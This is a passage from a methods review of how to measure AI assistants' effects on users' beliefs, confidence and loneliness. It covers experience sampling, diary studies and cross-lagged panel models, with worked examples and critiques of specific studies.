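People who keep answering may answer with less care. Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, reanalysed Eisele and colleagues' data, using the time students spent on each screen to identify careless answers. According to the abstract for the University of Oslo's *CREATE Seminar*, more frequent prompts increased the share of careless answers and made that share rise faster from day to day, while longer questionnaires did not. The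 students' own reports had showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps people skip long questionnaires but rush through ones that come too often.

Long questionnaires may also distort an EMA study's results. *The effects of design choices in ambulatory assessment studies on participant burden* summarises an experiment in which a longer questionnaire left compliance unchanged, but people's answers varied less from one prompt to the next and the within-person relationships between them were weaker. This effect could make a real link between using an assistant and feeling capable look smaller than it is. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes a small study of people who had answered prompts for many months, in which repetition led to more neutral answers. In a study of assistants, that change could be mistaken for a loss of confidence.

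A compliance rate of 75% is a reasonable and slightly cautious assumption for the protocol above. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, a review of studies of young people, found about 75% compliance in longer studies with several random prompts a day, compared with at least 90% in daily diaries. *In the moment, out of reach?* (Achterberg, 2026) reports 78% among 195 adolescents who received six prompts a day for 17 days, even though 88% of them faced phone restrictions at school. Missed prompts matter less if they are random, but Dora may miss hers just when she is busy and relying on the assistant.

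### Separating moments from people

EMA can show when something happens as well as to whom. *Contribution of Emotion Dynamics to Adolescent Psychosocial Well-Being* gives drinking as an example. Older research mostly linked high-risk drinking to the kind of people who experience distress, whereas studies with repeated prompts found that acute distress may predict when at-risk young adults drink. For assistant users, a standard model estimates the between-person and within-person differences at once:

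y_it = b0 + b1(x_it − x̄_i) + b2·x̄_i + u_i + e_it

Here y_it is person i's rating at prompt t, for example of how capable they feel. x_it is 1 if they have used the assistant since the previous prompt and 0 if not, and x̄_i is their average of x_it, the share of their prompts that followed some use. The difference x_it − x̄_i measures how far use before prompt t was above or below what is normal for that person.

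The coefficient b1 is the within-person difference between ratings given just after using the assistant and ratings given at other times. The coefficient b2 is the between-person difference, the gap in average rating between someone who has just used the assistant every time they are asked and someone who never has. The constant b0 is the expected average rating of someone who has never just used it when asked. The term u_i is how far a person's usual rating is above or below what their amount of use predicts, and e_it is whatever else raised or lowered the rating at that moment.

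The two coefficients can have opposite signs. Suppose b0 = 70, b1 = 5, b2 = −20, and u and e are zero. Dora has used the assistant before 8 of 10 prompts, and Milan, an invented colleague, before 2 of 10.

| | Dora | Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that follow use (x̄_i) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average rating | 70 − 20 × 0.8 = 54 | 70 − 20 × 0.2 = 66 |
| Rating after use | 54 + 5 × 0.2 = 55 | 66 + 5 × 0.8 = 70 |
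| Rating at other times | 54 − 5 × 0.8 = 50 | 66 − 5 × 0.2 = 65 |

Each of them feels 5 points more capable after using the assistant. But an analyst who pooled all 20 ratings would find an average of 58 after use (eight ratings of 55 and two of 70) and 62 at other times. The assistant would appear to lower people's sense of competence by 4 points, but only because Dora, who generally feels less capable, gave most of the after-use ratings.

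The negative b2 may only mean that people who feel less capable use an assistant more. Even b1 can be misleading if something about the moment affects both use and confidence.

### When doubt comes first

Dora may open the assistant because she is doubting herself. Suppose she usually rates her competence at 50, and half of any dip remains at the next survey prompt. At 11:00 she is stuck on a letter and answers 40. She asks the assistant for help, and at 13:30 she answers 45, as she would have without it.

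Compared with her usual 50, the rating after use is 5 points low, so the model above would suggest that the assistant undermines her. Compared with her previous answer it is 5 points high, which would suggest that the assistant helps. To get the right answer, zero, researchers have to compare this moment with other moments that followed an equally low rating. They do so by adding the previous rating to the model as a lagged term:

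y_it = b0 + b1(x_it − x̄_i) + b2·x̄_i + b3(y_i,t−1 − ȳ_i) + u_i + e_it

In the example b3 is 0.5, so a previous rating 10 points below Dora's average ȳ_i predicts a current rating 5 points below it. This accounts for the whole difference between her current rating and her average, so none of it is attributed to b1. Researchers can also test whether a low rating at one prompt predicts use of the assistant before the next.

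Estimating lagged terms requires pairs of consecutive answers, and missed prompts quickly reduce the number of pairs. Five prompts a day make four pairs. If Dora answers each prompt with a probability of 75%, independently of the others, she answers both prompts in a pair 56% of the time, which gives about 32 pairs from her 52 answers over 14 days. The gaps between prompts also vary because the prompts come at random times. Shirai and colleagues used a continuous-time model, which accounts for the length of each gap by treating ratings as samples from a process that continues between prompts.

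The previous rating can only account for doubt that a prompt recorded. If Dora gets stuck at noon and opens the assistant at 12:05, her 11:00 rating won't reflect that doubt. Asking her a short question when she opens the assistant would help, provided the researchers' software can detect that moment. Time pressure may also lower her confidence and lead her to use the assistant, so the protocol asks about it. Some causes will always be missing from the questions, so even a carefully lagged b1 is weaker evidence of an effect than an estimate from random assignment.

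### Studies of assistant users

Few researchers have used EMA with people who talk to assistants, and the studies so far concern mood and loneliness. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 102 adults who already used role-play companions, chatbots that play a fixed character. For seven days, participants chatted with a character on a platform the researchers had built. The platform prompted them to rate their mood with emojis at the first login of the day, after five minutes of chat and after ten. A week without chatting followed, and participants filled in a depression questionnaire on days 0, 7 and 14.

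Deng and colleagues collected 2,142 mood ratings, three a day from each of 102 people over seven days, with none missing. This response rate isn't comparable with the compliance rates above, because the prompts appeared in the middle of a chat, where they are hard to miss, and the 102 people are only those who completed the study.

The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood tended to rise over the three ratings of a day in every group, though the rise could be due to chance in the 12 people whose main problem was social anxiety. Their mood declined between the first day and the sixth. Someone can feel better after each chat but worse over the week, and researchers who measured mood only before and after a chat would find only the improvement.

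The design can't show that the companion caused either change. The study had no group without a companion, and it collected ratings only at logins and during chats, so it had none from the rest of the day for comparison. Ten minutes of any pleasant activity might lift mood as much. Deng and colleagues also report that depression rose again in a group of ten people after they stopped chatting. They give p = 0.040, but their test statistic, Z = 1.05, corresponds to a p of about 0.29, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

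*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* includes a week-long study in which people felt less lonely right after using a companion. Neither study measured beliefs about the world, or whether people felt more or less capable. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed how chatbot conversations affect suicide risk or help-seeking over time in young users at risk. They propose asking participants several times a day about mood, suicidal thoughts and sources of support, and matching the answers by time to transcripts of their chatbot conversations. Researchers could then check whether a change in mood came before or after a conversation, and what the conversation was about.

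### Interviews about a single moment

Fixed questions can only detect changes that the researchers anticipated. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, descriptive experience sampling. A beeper goes off at a random moment, and an interviewer later helps the person describe what, if anything, was in their mind at that instant. Dora might report that she was composing a sentence in her head in the assistant's style, which no slider would have recorded. The interviews require trained experts, so studies rarely include more than ten people.

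Carmon and colleagues worked with Russell Hurlburt, who invented the method, to build an AI interviewer that would remove this limit. Their first version imitated transcripts of expert interviews and did badly. It strayed from the moment of the beep, accepted vague answers and was too agreeable with the participant.

The current version first scores each description on up to eleven qualities, such as whether it concerns the exact moment of the beep and whether the person has separated what they experienced from what they inferred. It then updates a record of what the interview has established, treating anything new as uncertain until further answers confirm it. Finally, it picks the weakest point and asks one question that doesn't suggest an answer. It is instructed never to praise the participant, confirm an interpretation or override an "I don't know".

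The team has not yet validated the interviewer against human experts. It would also be difficult to use in a study of AI assistants, because each interview is a conversation with an AI, so a comparison group that was supposed to go without AI would be talking to one after every beep.

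## Diary studies

Diary entries are mostly in participants' own words, so they can include changes that researchers didn't think to ask about. But participants tend to write when they have something to say, and researchers have to interpret what they write.

### When people write

Some researchers ask for an entry after each use. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) recruited people who regularly turned to assistants for emotional support. Within a few hours of each conversation of this kind, participants filled in a 12-question form and could attach the transcript. Over two weeks, the 24 people who finished supplied 92 entries and 75 transcripts, an average of just under four entries each, where the minimum was three. Either they had few such conversations or many of them stopped writing once they had reached the minimum.

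Other researchers ask for one entry a day. In *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), 20 newcomers to Social.AI, a social platform full of AI agents, recorded their interactions, feelings and reflections daily for a week. If Dora writes in the evening, she can include what a colleague said at lunch about something the assistant told her at breakfast, but she may have forgotten the assistant's exact words. *Say It My Way* (2026) combined the two forms. Blind users of Be My AI, an assistant that describes images, sent in a link and a short description for each interaction over ten days and answered a few questions at the end of each day. They had to submit at least 25 interactions, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often they would otherwise have used it.

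In a retrospective diary, people reread old chats and pick out the exchanges that mattered. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, studied 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. After an interview, 12 of them spent up to a week adding screenshots from their chat history to an online board with 13 prompts, such as how the relationship began. Another submitted a full chat log instead. Some of these relationships had lasted more than a year, so a week of daily entries would have missed most of the turning points. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which appears to describe the same participants, adds that people still in a relationship could include chats from the diary week.

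Old chats preserve what both sides wrote, but people still have to remember what they believed at the time. A study's prompts can also steer their answers. Chen and Hiniker offered participants sentences to complete, including one with the words "I realized the relationship had changed because I felt". Participants could rewrite or skip it, but someone who had noticed no change might well have looked for one after reading it.

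### What an entry contains

An entry about a possible change of belief needs only a few questions. Dora might answer them like this on the evening she asked about her electricity bill:

| Question | Dora's answer |
|---|---|
| What did you ask the assistant, and why? | Why my bill has gone up. It's a third higher than last year. |
| Which part of the reply mattered to you, if any? (Paste it here.) | The part about reactors running on days without wind. |
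| Did it change what you think? If so, how? | A bit. I thought wind could replace them completely. |
| Did you check it anywhere else? | I asked a colleague. She agreed but worries about the waste. |
| Did anything else today make you think about this? | The power cut. Everyone at work was talking about it. |

In her diary entry, Dora names the argument that impressed her, the reply it came from and the person she checked it with. She also mentions the power cut, another possible cause. A slider would have recorded only that her rating moved from 40 to 47. Dora may still be wrong about which of these changed her mind, and writing the entry may have made her think harder about nuclear power.

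For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients in China fill in a longer diary form every day for four weeks. Patients named the assistant they had consulted, said why they had used it, pasted a link to the conversation or a screenshot of it, and described its effect on their mood. If they had also seen a doctor that day, they explained how the advice differed. One patient's doctor had recommended a course of light and ozone therapy. An assistant told her that one seven-day round was enough and that more could do damage, so she decided to stop after one. She then asked the doctor, who confirmed that this was a viable option. If the study had only collected ratings of her trust in doctors, it might have recorded a dip and a recovery without the events behind them.

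Many researchers end a diary study with an exit interview. Cao and colleagues chose entries that seemed ambiguous or described important decisions, and asked the patients to explain them. Interviewers can also find out whether and how a belief recorded in the first week has changed. For *If I Can See You* (2026), researchers turned entries from a three-week diary about AI companions into pictures and showed them to participants during the interview. Pictures may help participants remember, but they may also add details that weren't in the entries.

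### From entries to codes

Researchers compare hundreds of entries by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages, such as "changed mind about treatment" or "checked with a doctor". Three members of Cao's team first coded the same 165 entries independently, discussed their disagreements and wrote a codebook defining the codes. Two of them then coded the rest and grouped the codes into broader themes.

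If researchers want to count changes of belief, they need to know whether two people would find the same ones. The share of entries on which coders agree can mislead them when a code is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 entries and each marks five as containing a changed belief, but they have only two of those entries in common. They still agree on 94 entries, because both left 92 unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

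κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of entries on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected if each had marked five entries at random. In the example p_e = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these coders don't yet share a definition of a changed belief.

*Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models* (Fan and Liu, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 for diary codes such as "new insight" and "emotional release". *Sustainable AI* (Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also works with more than two coders, and reports 0.96 for the gains students attributed to AI and 0.90 for the losses. These scores are high, though an overall score can hide poor agreement on a rare code.

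Volpato and colleagues had one researcher do the coding and did not calculate an agreement score. They used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the method, and the coder kept a journal about their own assumptions. Coding this way is reasonable for discovering themes but a weak basis for saying how often something happened. Even perfect agreement between coders shows only that they read the entries the same way, and the person who wrote the entries may still be mistaken.

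### Changed beliefs about the world

Patients in Cao and colleagues' study wrote 587 entries about consultations, of which 478 concerned only assistants, 29 only doctors and 80 both. Several patients changed their beliefs about their symptoms. A woman with an inflamed ear wrote that an assistant had warned her of possible nerve damage and that she immediately decided to go to hospital for an examination. Another read that normal changes last a day or two, while worrying ones are painful and last more than three days, and concluded that hers were normal.

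The researchers chose not to correct anything the assistants told patients, and they did not analyse the wording of the conversations in detail. The entries therefore show what patients came to believe, but not whether it was true or whether the assistant had said it. Patients' beliefs about the assistant also changed. One woman first thought of it as a machine reciting rules, but in her 25th entry she compared it to an old friend.

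Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants wondered whether their AI companion could join them in the physical world or after death, or firmly believed it could. Few people would think to ask about this in a questionnaire. One man, who had wondered since childhood what happens when people die, imagined dying and waking up in his companion's arms. It is hard to say how much the companions contributed to these beliefs, because nobody had asked the participants about the afterlife before the relationships began.

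Participants' beliefs about human partners also shifted. One woman's companion played a multimillionaire, and for a time she thought such a man might be easy to find. Another participant now wanted a slightly more obedient partner but admitted that this was unrealistic.

### Changed self-image

Fan and Liu looked for changes in how people told their own stories. They recruited 16 adults in China with mild to moderate distress, who talked to the assistant Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks. Participants rated their mood before and after the sessions and wrote about any new insight. The researchers interviewed them at the start and again two weeks after the last session. They matched each diary entry to its transcript so they could trace a new way of describing a problem back to the assistant's reply.

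The overlap between participants' words and the assistant's rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth. By then, a quarter of participants wrote that the assistant had given them a new way to see a problem, such as treating a conflict at work as a chance to practise being assertive. Scores on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4 (d = 0.76, though the paper doesn't state which standard deviation this uses).

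People often pick up the vocabulary of whoever they talk to, so using the assistant's words is only weak evidence that they share its view. The diaries are better evidence, because some participants described using the new framing outside the sessions. But people who join a study while distressed may feel better a month later even without an assistant, and one participant credited typing out their worries every week, which they could have done on their own. Fan and Liu also report that people who saw the assistant as more empathic adopted more of its language (r = 0.44, p = 0.04). With 16 people, an ordinary two-sided test gives a p of about 0.09, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

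Diefenbach and colleagues asked 32 students to note their encounters with AI for ten days, along with what they gained and lost. The students received no prompts and handed in a summary at the end. The researchers extracted 720 statements, including 173 about gains and 232 about losses. Saving time was the most common gain (22% of gains), and losing skills was the most common loss (23% of losses). The researchers suggest that AI can make people feel competent while depriving them of the practice they need to become competent.

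The study didn't test anyone's skills, and ten days is a short time to notice them fading. Some of the statements also read like opinions about people in general, such as "You become lazy and no longer read on your own". The statements are good evidence that students worry about losing skills, but much weaker evidence that these students had lost any or had come to see themselves as less able.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how capable people feel. It is an ethnography of 51 daily AI users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants recorded short videos about three notable experiences with AI, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Twelve participants did a second interview with a friend or relative, who could contradict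 them.

Participants most often reported a gain in perceived agency, which Beacock and colleagues use to mean a general feeling of being able to shape one's life. Shirai and colleagues used an app to track a narrower feeling, that of controlling one's own actions. Participants felt better able to finish tasks, think clearly, handle emotions, and deal with other people and, less often, institutions. A business owner said that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. She kept using her chatbot even though, hours before a meeting with investors, it had failed to produce the promised presentation.

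The gains were largest among people whose lives were least stable, and some confident people with settled lives reported none. People who doubted their own judgment had greater swings in self-worth. One woman kept asking ChatGPT to revise her emails, then berated herself for wasting time and concluded that its writing was much better than hers. She said she had thought that way her whole life, so the assistant may have reinforced this belief rather than created it. An average across all 51 people would have hidden these differences.

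Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may come with a later loss of ability. Google funded the study, employs four of its nine authors, and makes one of the chatbots that participants used.

Chen and Hiniker's participants said more about their own worth. The man who imagined an afterlife with his companion said she had helped him believe he deserved to be loved. Another participant said her companion had helped her make friends at college by repeatedly telling her that she was funnier than she thought. A third felt more confident because of their companion's constant compliments, but less able to comfort other people.

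### Missing people and missing days

These samples are small and consist of people willing to write or talk about AI. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online communities for AI companions and contacted people who had already spoken publicly about their relationships. Cao and colleagues began with 42 patients. Seven dropped out, and the researchers excluded ten more because their entries were too short or had too little to do with their health. Some of those ten may have written little because the assistant made little difference to them. If so, excluding them made assistants look more important than they were.

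Diary studies can also easily miss uneventful days. Cao and colleagues asked patients to write "No consultation today" when nothing had happened, but paid them $1.50 only for entries about a consultation. The 25 patients reported a consultation on 84% of days, and the payment may have encouraged some of them. In the students' diary, a day without an entry could mean that a student hadn't used AI, hadn't noticed it or had forgotten to write. Researchers can reduce both problems by asking for a one-tap entry on uneventful days and paying the same for every entry.

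Neither these diary studies nor the ethnography had a comparison group without an assistant. When participants say that AI made them more confident, they are giving their own theory of what caused the change. Chen and Hiniker warn against reading their results as causal effects, and Beacock and colleagues call for surveys, experiments and analyses of chat logs to follow up their own results.

Defenders of diaries reply that researchers need to know what to measure in these later studies. Without diaries and interviews, researchers surveying people with AI companions would probably ask about loneliness but not the afterlife. Participants also supply wording that other users will recognise. The woman with the emails could inspire the item "Whatever an assistant writes is better than what I could write", which people could rate from 0 to 100 in every wave. The reply is convincing as long as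 researchers then test the item on people who didn't volunteer to keep a diary.

*Bloom* (2025), a field study of an exercise app, collected open accounts from participants who had a chatbot coach and from a comparison group. The coached participants described changes in their beliefs about exercise and their own abilities more specifically, and often credited the coach's supportive tone. In the surveys, they also showed larger gains in seeing themselves as active people and in finding exercise easy. But reported physical activity rose by a similar amount in both groups, which the coached participants' accounts alone could not have revealed. Researchers could test the participants' explanation that a supportive tone helped by giving some users a coach that offers the same advice in a neutral tone.

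## Panel surveys of people who already use assistants

In a panel survey, researchers can repeatedly ask thousands of people the same questions for a year or more, whereas the diary studies above followed a few dozen people at most. Participants report in each wave how much they have used their assistants and what they believe, so that researchers can look at which changed first. The researchers don't give anyone an assistant or take one away.

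A single survey can't show whether heavy users doubt their writing because of the assistant or turned to it because they already had doubts. With a second wave of the survey, researchers can check whether people who used an assistant heavily in January rate their writing lower in May than their January ratings would predict. A drop in May can't have caused the use in January, but something else may have caused both. For example, someone who started a harder job in December may have turned to the assistant at once and lost confidence slowly over the spring.

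A panel can also miss an effect if its waves are so close together that the effect has not happened yet, or so far apart that it has faded. Most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation fades within months, so a panel with yearly waves would mainly detect effects that continued use renews.

Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, advise researchers to define the effect they want to estimate before they choose the interval between survey waves. For example, a question about how smartphone use affects well-being the next day implies daily measurements. Across the 174 samples in *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects* (Orth, Meier and colleagues, 2022), the median gap between the first two waves was exactly one year, which suggests that many researchers choose intervals for convenience.

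### The cross-lagged panel model

Researchers usually study the order of changes with the cross-lagged panel model. It accounted for more than 90% of the models in a review of 270 studies of two-way influence, according to Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*. The model predicts each variable from both variables in the previous wave:

y_it = α_y + β_y·y_i,t−1 + γ_y·x_i,t−1 + d_y,it

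x_it = α_x + β_x·x_i,t−1 + γ_x·y_i,t−1 + d_x,it

Here y_it is person i's belief in wave t, such as how good they think their writing is, and x_it is how much they use an assistant. The α terms are constants, the β terms measure how strongly each variable depends on its own previous value, and the d terms cover everything else. The cross-lagged coefficients are γ_y and γ_x. If γ_y is negative, among people who gave the same rating in the previous wave, those who used an assistant more in that wave give lower ratings in the current one. If γ_x is negative, people with lower ratings go on to use an assistant more.

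The model can show an effect where there is none. In a hypothetical panel, half the people are heavy users and half are light users, and using an assistant never changes how they rate their own writing. Heavy users normally spend 8 hours a week with an assistant and rate their writing at 40, while light users spend 4 hours and rate theirs at 60. In each wave, one coin flip puts a person's use 2 hours above or below its normal level, and a separate flip puts their rating 10 points above or below its normal level.

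Some people in both groups will answer 50 in the first wave, which is higher than usual for the heavy users and lower than usual for the light users. In the second wave, the heavy users among them return to their usual average of 40, and the light users to 60. An analyst who compares people with the same first answer will therefore see heavy users losing confidence and light users gaining it. When fitted to the whole panel, the model gives γ_y = −1.67, so each extra hour of use appears to lower the next rating by 1.67 points. The model also falsely estimates that a rating 10 points lower adds 40 minutes of use a week.

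### Removing stable differences

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed a version that first separates each person's usual level from their ups and downs:

x_it = μ_xt + I_xi + x*_it

y_it = μ_yt + I_yi + y*_it

The μ terms are the averages of the whole panel in wave t, so they absorb any news that moves everyone equally. I_xi and I_yi, the random intercepts, are how far a person's usual levels are above or below those averages. What remains, x*_it and y*_it, is how far the person is from their own usual level in that wave. The cross-lagged equations then connect only these deviations:

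y*_it = β_y·y*_i,t−1 + γ_y·x*_i,t−1 + d*_y,it

x*_it = β_x·x*_i,t−1 + γ_x·y*_i,t−1 + d*_x,it

In the invented panel, the two kinds of people who first answered 50 now look different from the start:

| | Heavy users on a good day | Light users on a bad day |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 50 | 50 |
| Usual rating (μ + I) | 40 | 60 |
| First deviation (y*) | +10 | −10 |
| Average second rating | 40 | 60 |
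| Average second deviation | 0 | 0 |

Both groups have returned to normal. How much they used the assistant makes no difference either. Heavy users who spent 10 hours a week with it in the first wave have an average score of 40 in the second, and so do those who spent 6. The random-intercept model therefore correctly gives γ_y = 0.

This version needs at least three waves, because with only two, a lasting difference between people looks the same as one that is slowly fading. In the example, ratings correlate at 0.5 whether they are one wave apart or two. The original model, fitted to the first two waves, predicts a correlation of 0.33 for ratings two waves apart, and testing that prediction requires a third wave. Of the 270 studies in the review that Usami describes, 39% had only two waves.

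The choice of model also matters with real data. Usami fitted both models to six waves of answers from 4,671 Minnesota adolescents about how much smoking they saw in films and how much they smoked. The cross-lagged coefficients differed between the models in size, statistical significance and even sign, and the random-intercept model fitted the data better.

The preprint *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the original model to randomly selected pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, limited to pairs with a correlation between 0.20 and 0.70. In 98% of the pairs, at least one "effect" was statistically significant. If almost any two correlated variables produce a significant result, a significant result for assistant use and self-doubt is very weak evidence that either affects the other. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is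 Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) used simulated data to show that the model can also underestimate real effects.

### The dispute over the newer model

Defenders of the original model object that many theories are about lasting differences between people, as Hamaker (2023) notes in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*. Suppose that years of using an assistant had lowered heavy users' opinion of their own writing before the panel began. The random intercept would remove this effect along with every other stable difference, so the analysis would not detect it.

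*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that it is often reasonable to adjust for measured characteristics instead of using a random intercept. For assistant users, these might include education, type of work and self-confidence before they first used one. This works if the list is complete. In the invented panel, researchers would have to know and measure whatever made the heavy users doubt themselves, whereas the random intercept removes its influence even if they don't know what it is.

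Random intercepts don't remove the influence of things that change over time, such as Dora's new job. Rohrer and Murayama give the example of a party, which makes people talkative at once but may keep them happy for days. Talkativeness on one day would then predict happiness on the next, even if talking had no effect and the analysis adjusted for happiness on the first day. Researchers can ask about likely causes of this kind in every wave. In *Controlling for Time-Varying Confounding in the Longitudinal Fixed-Effects Model*, Yu and Finkel propose a statistical check for unmeasured causes.

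Fast effects cause another problem. An assistant can change Dora's mind within minutes, but a panel with waves four months apart relates her use in one wave to her belief in the next. Rohrer and Murayama warn that such same-wave effects bias the cross-lagged estimates, and that these models usually can't estimate immediate and delayed effects at the same time.

Neither model separates real short-term changes from measurement error, which is a particular concern when a survey measures each belief with only one slider. Usami describes a model that does, but it requires at least four waves and may need about ten to give stable estimates.

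The effects that researchers find are usually small. Orth and colleagues found a median standardized coefficient of 0.07 for the original model and 0.05 for the random-intercept version. On a slider with a standard deviation of 20, 0.07 means that a person whose use is one standard deviation higher will answer 1.4 points differently in the next wave.

"Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects" argues that cross-lagged coefficients should be small, because a person's previous answer already explains most of the next one. It proposes calling 0.03 small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large. Small effects can also add up. If 70% of any shift remains at the next wave, and use stays one standard deviation higher, a 1.4-point shift would eventually grow to about 4.7 points.

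But these benchmarks describe the effects that researchers typically publish, and those effects aren't necessarily real. In the invented panel, where the assistant had no effect, the original model's standardized coefficient is −0.33, nearly three times the benchmark for a large effect. For the randomly selected pairs, the median coefficient was larger than the median in the literature. Orth and colleagues also compared 146 effects that researchers had estimated with both models. The average difference was close to zero, but the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37, so the choice of model can greatly change the estimate in any one study.

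Rohrer and Murayama still think that repeated observations with a suitable statistical model will often be "less wrong" than a single survey. That seems fair if the researchers say which causes that change over time they measured and which they had to assume had no effect.

### Loneliness and companionship over a year

Folk and Dunn followed adults in four countries for 12 months to find out whether loneliness leads people to chatbots or chatbots make people lonelier (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Of the 2,149 participants, half were in the UK, 28% in the US, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. Their average age was 40. Folk and Dunn surveyed them four times, four months apart, and 979 people completed all four surveys. These details come from Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*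 (2026).

In each wave, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for example to ask for advice on life decisions or to have regular conversations. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. A single question asked how emotionally isolated people had felt from others during the same period, and a broader measure covered their overall social connection. The two measures gave different results:

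| Measure | Does loneliness predict later chatbot use? | Does chatbot use predict later loneliness? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, more isolated people later used chatbots more | Yes, people who used chatbots more later felt more isolated |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes, less connected people later used chatbots more | No significant effect |

In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggested that chatbot use affects feelings of isolation more than people's stable self-image. "We wouldn't necessarily expect it to reshape our whole self-image," she said. This is plausible, but a stable measure changes little between waves, so an effect on it is harder to detect. Also, finding a significant result for one measure but not the other doesn't by itself show that the two effects differ.

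The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots appeared with both measures, so it is stronger than the evidence for the reverse, which depends on one question. Folk and Dunn asked about some other possible causes that could change during the year, namely major events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. A breakup tended to precede lower social connection but not more chatbot use, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link between the two, though events that the survey didn't ask about still could. In any given wave, only 26% to 30% of participants reported social use, so much less of the data concerns social users than the full sample size suggests. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

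Folk and Dunn's finding is compatible with studies in which people felt less lonely right after using a companion chatbot. A chat might comfort a user for an evening but also make them less likely to phone a friend, and by the next survey wave the missed calls could matter more than the comfort. Folk and Dunn suggest that chatbots may replace some human contact in this way.

Feeling isolated is an emotion rather than a belief. People's judgment of their social connection is closer to a belief about themselves, but it doesn't show whether they think they are capable or worth listening to. Neither measure covers beliefs about politics or facts.

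### Six months of ChatGPT use in Japan

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) reports a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults. The researchers distinguished seven uses: conversation, asking questions, seeking advice, writing sentences, programming, organising data and translation. They tested whether each use was related to well-being, and whether loneliness accounted for the relationship. They compared people at one point in time and used a latent change model, which relates changes in one variable to changes in another.

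At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice more often were lonelier and, through that loneliness, had lower well-being. The analysis of change over six months didn't show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-term. But there may also be no effect, since lonely people could just be more likely to ask ChatGPT for advice. A stable difference between people would appear in a single survey but not in an analysis of change.

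Organising data with ChatGPT was associated with higher well-being at a single point in time, and loneliness didn't explain the link. In the summary of results, programming was the only use associated with a decline in well-being over the six months, and again loneliness didn't explain the link. A stressful project at work could have led people to program more and also made them less happy. The result could also be due to chance. If none of seven uses had any effect, seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive.

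The main outcomes were again feelings and general well-being. Separating the seven uses would be just as valuable in a panel about beliefs, because asking an assistant about the news might affect Dora's view of nuclear power, while asking it to translate a letter is unlikely to.

### A month of language practice

The third study did measure a belief people held about themselves. *Mobile language app learners' self-efficacy increases after using generative AI* (2025) followed 385 people learning French or Spanish on Duolingo. For a month, they used two features based on GPT-4, one for practising conversations and one that explained their mistakes. Before and after, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I'm confident in my ability to speak in French/Spanish".

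Of the 385 learners, 153 were subscribers who already had the features, and 232 received free access for the study. Self-efficacy rose significantly on one of seven statements among the subscribers and on six among those given free access. The researchers suggest that novelty may explain part of this difference. They excluded people who fell short of a minimum level of use from the 385.

"Rose significantly" has an unusual meaning here. The researchers reduced the six-point answers to "agree" or "disagree" and tested whether people who had disagreed at first were more likely than not to agree a month later. This test leaves out anyone who went from agreeing to disagreeing. It can also miss a real increase. If 40% of those who disagreed switched to agreeing and nobody else changed their answer, average confidence would rise but the test would not detect it.

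The raw percentages are more informative. In the second group, between 61% and 79% of those who had disagreed with a statement later agreed with it, while only 2% to 7% of those who had agreed later disagreed. If people's answers had only varied around a stable level, about as many would have moved down as up. These learners did become more confident, at least by their own report.

It is unclear whether the AI features caused the change. The study had no control group, and anyone who practises French every day for a month is likely to feel better prepared to speak it. Most of the course content was the same as in the free version of the app. Learners who used the AI features more didn't report significantly higher self-efficacy at the end than those who used them less, although everyone had to use them a fair amount to stay in the study. Nobody took a language test, so the learners may have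 become more confident without getting better at French.

All six authors worked for Duolingo, which sells the features, funded the study and approved its design. The paper discloses this and acknowledges that the study had no control group. The company's involvement matters most where readers have to trust the authors' choices. They asked about 17 statements but analysed only seven, chosen because later user research had found them most relevant to the features. Duolingo owns the data and hasn't released them, so outsiders can't check the results for the other ten.

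Duolingo could test the AI features by giving them to a random half of a new group of learners and asking the other half to practise for the same time without them. If both halves gained equally in confidence, the features would not explain the gain.

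## Trials that assign people to different versions of an assistant

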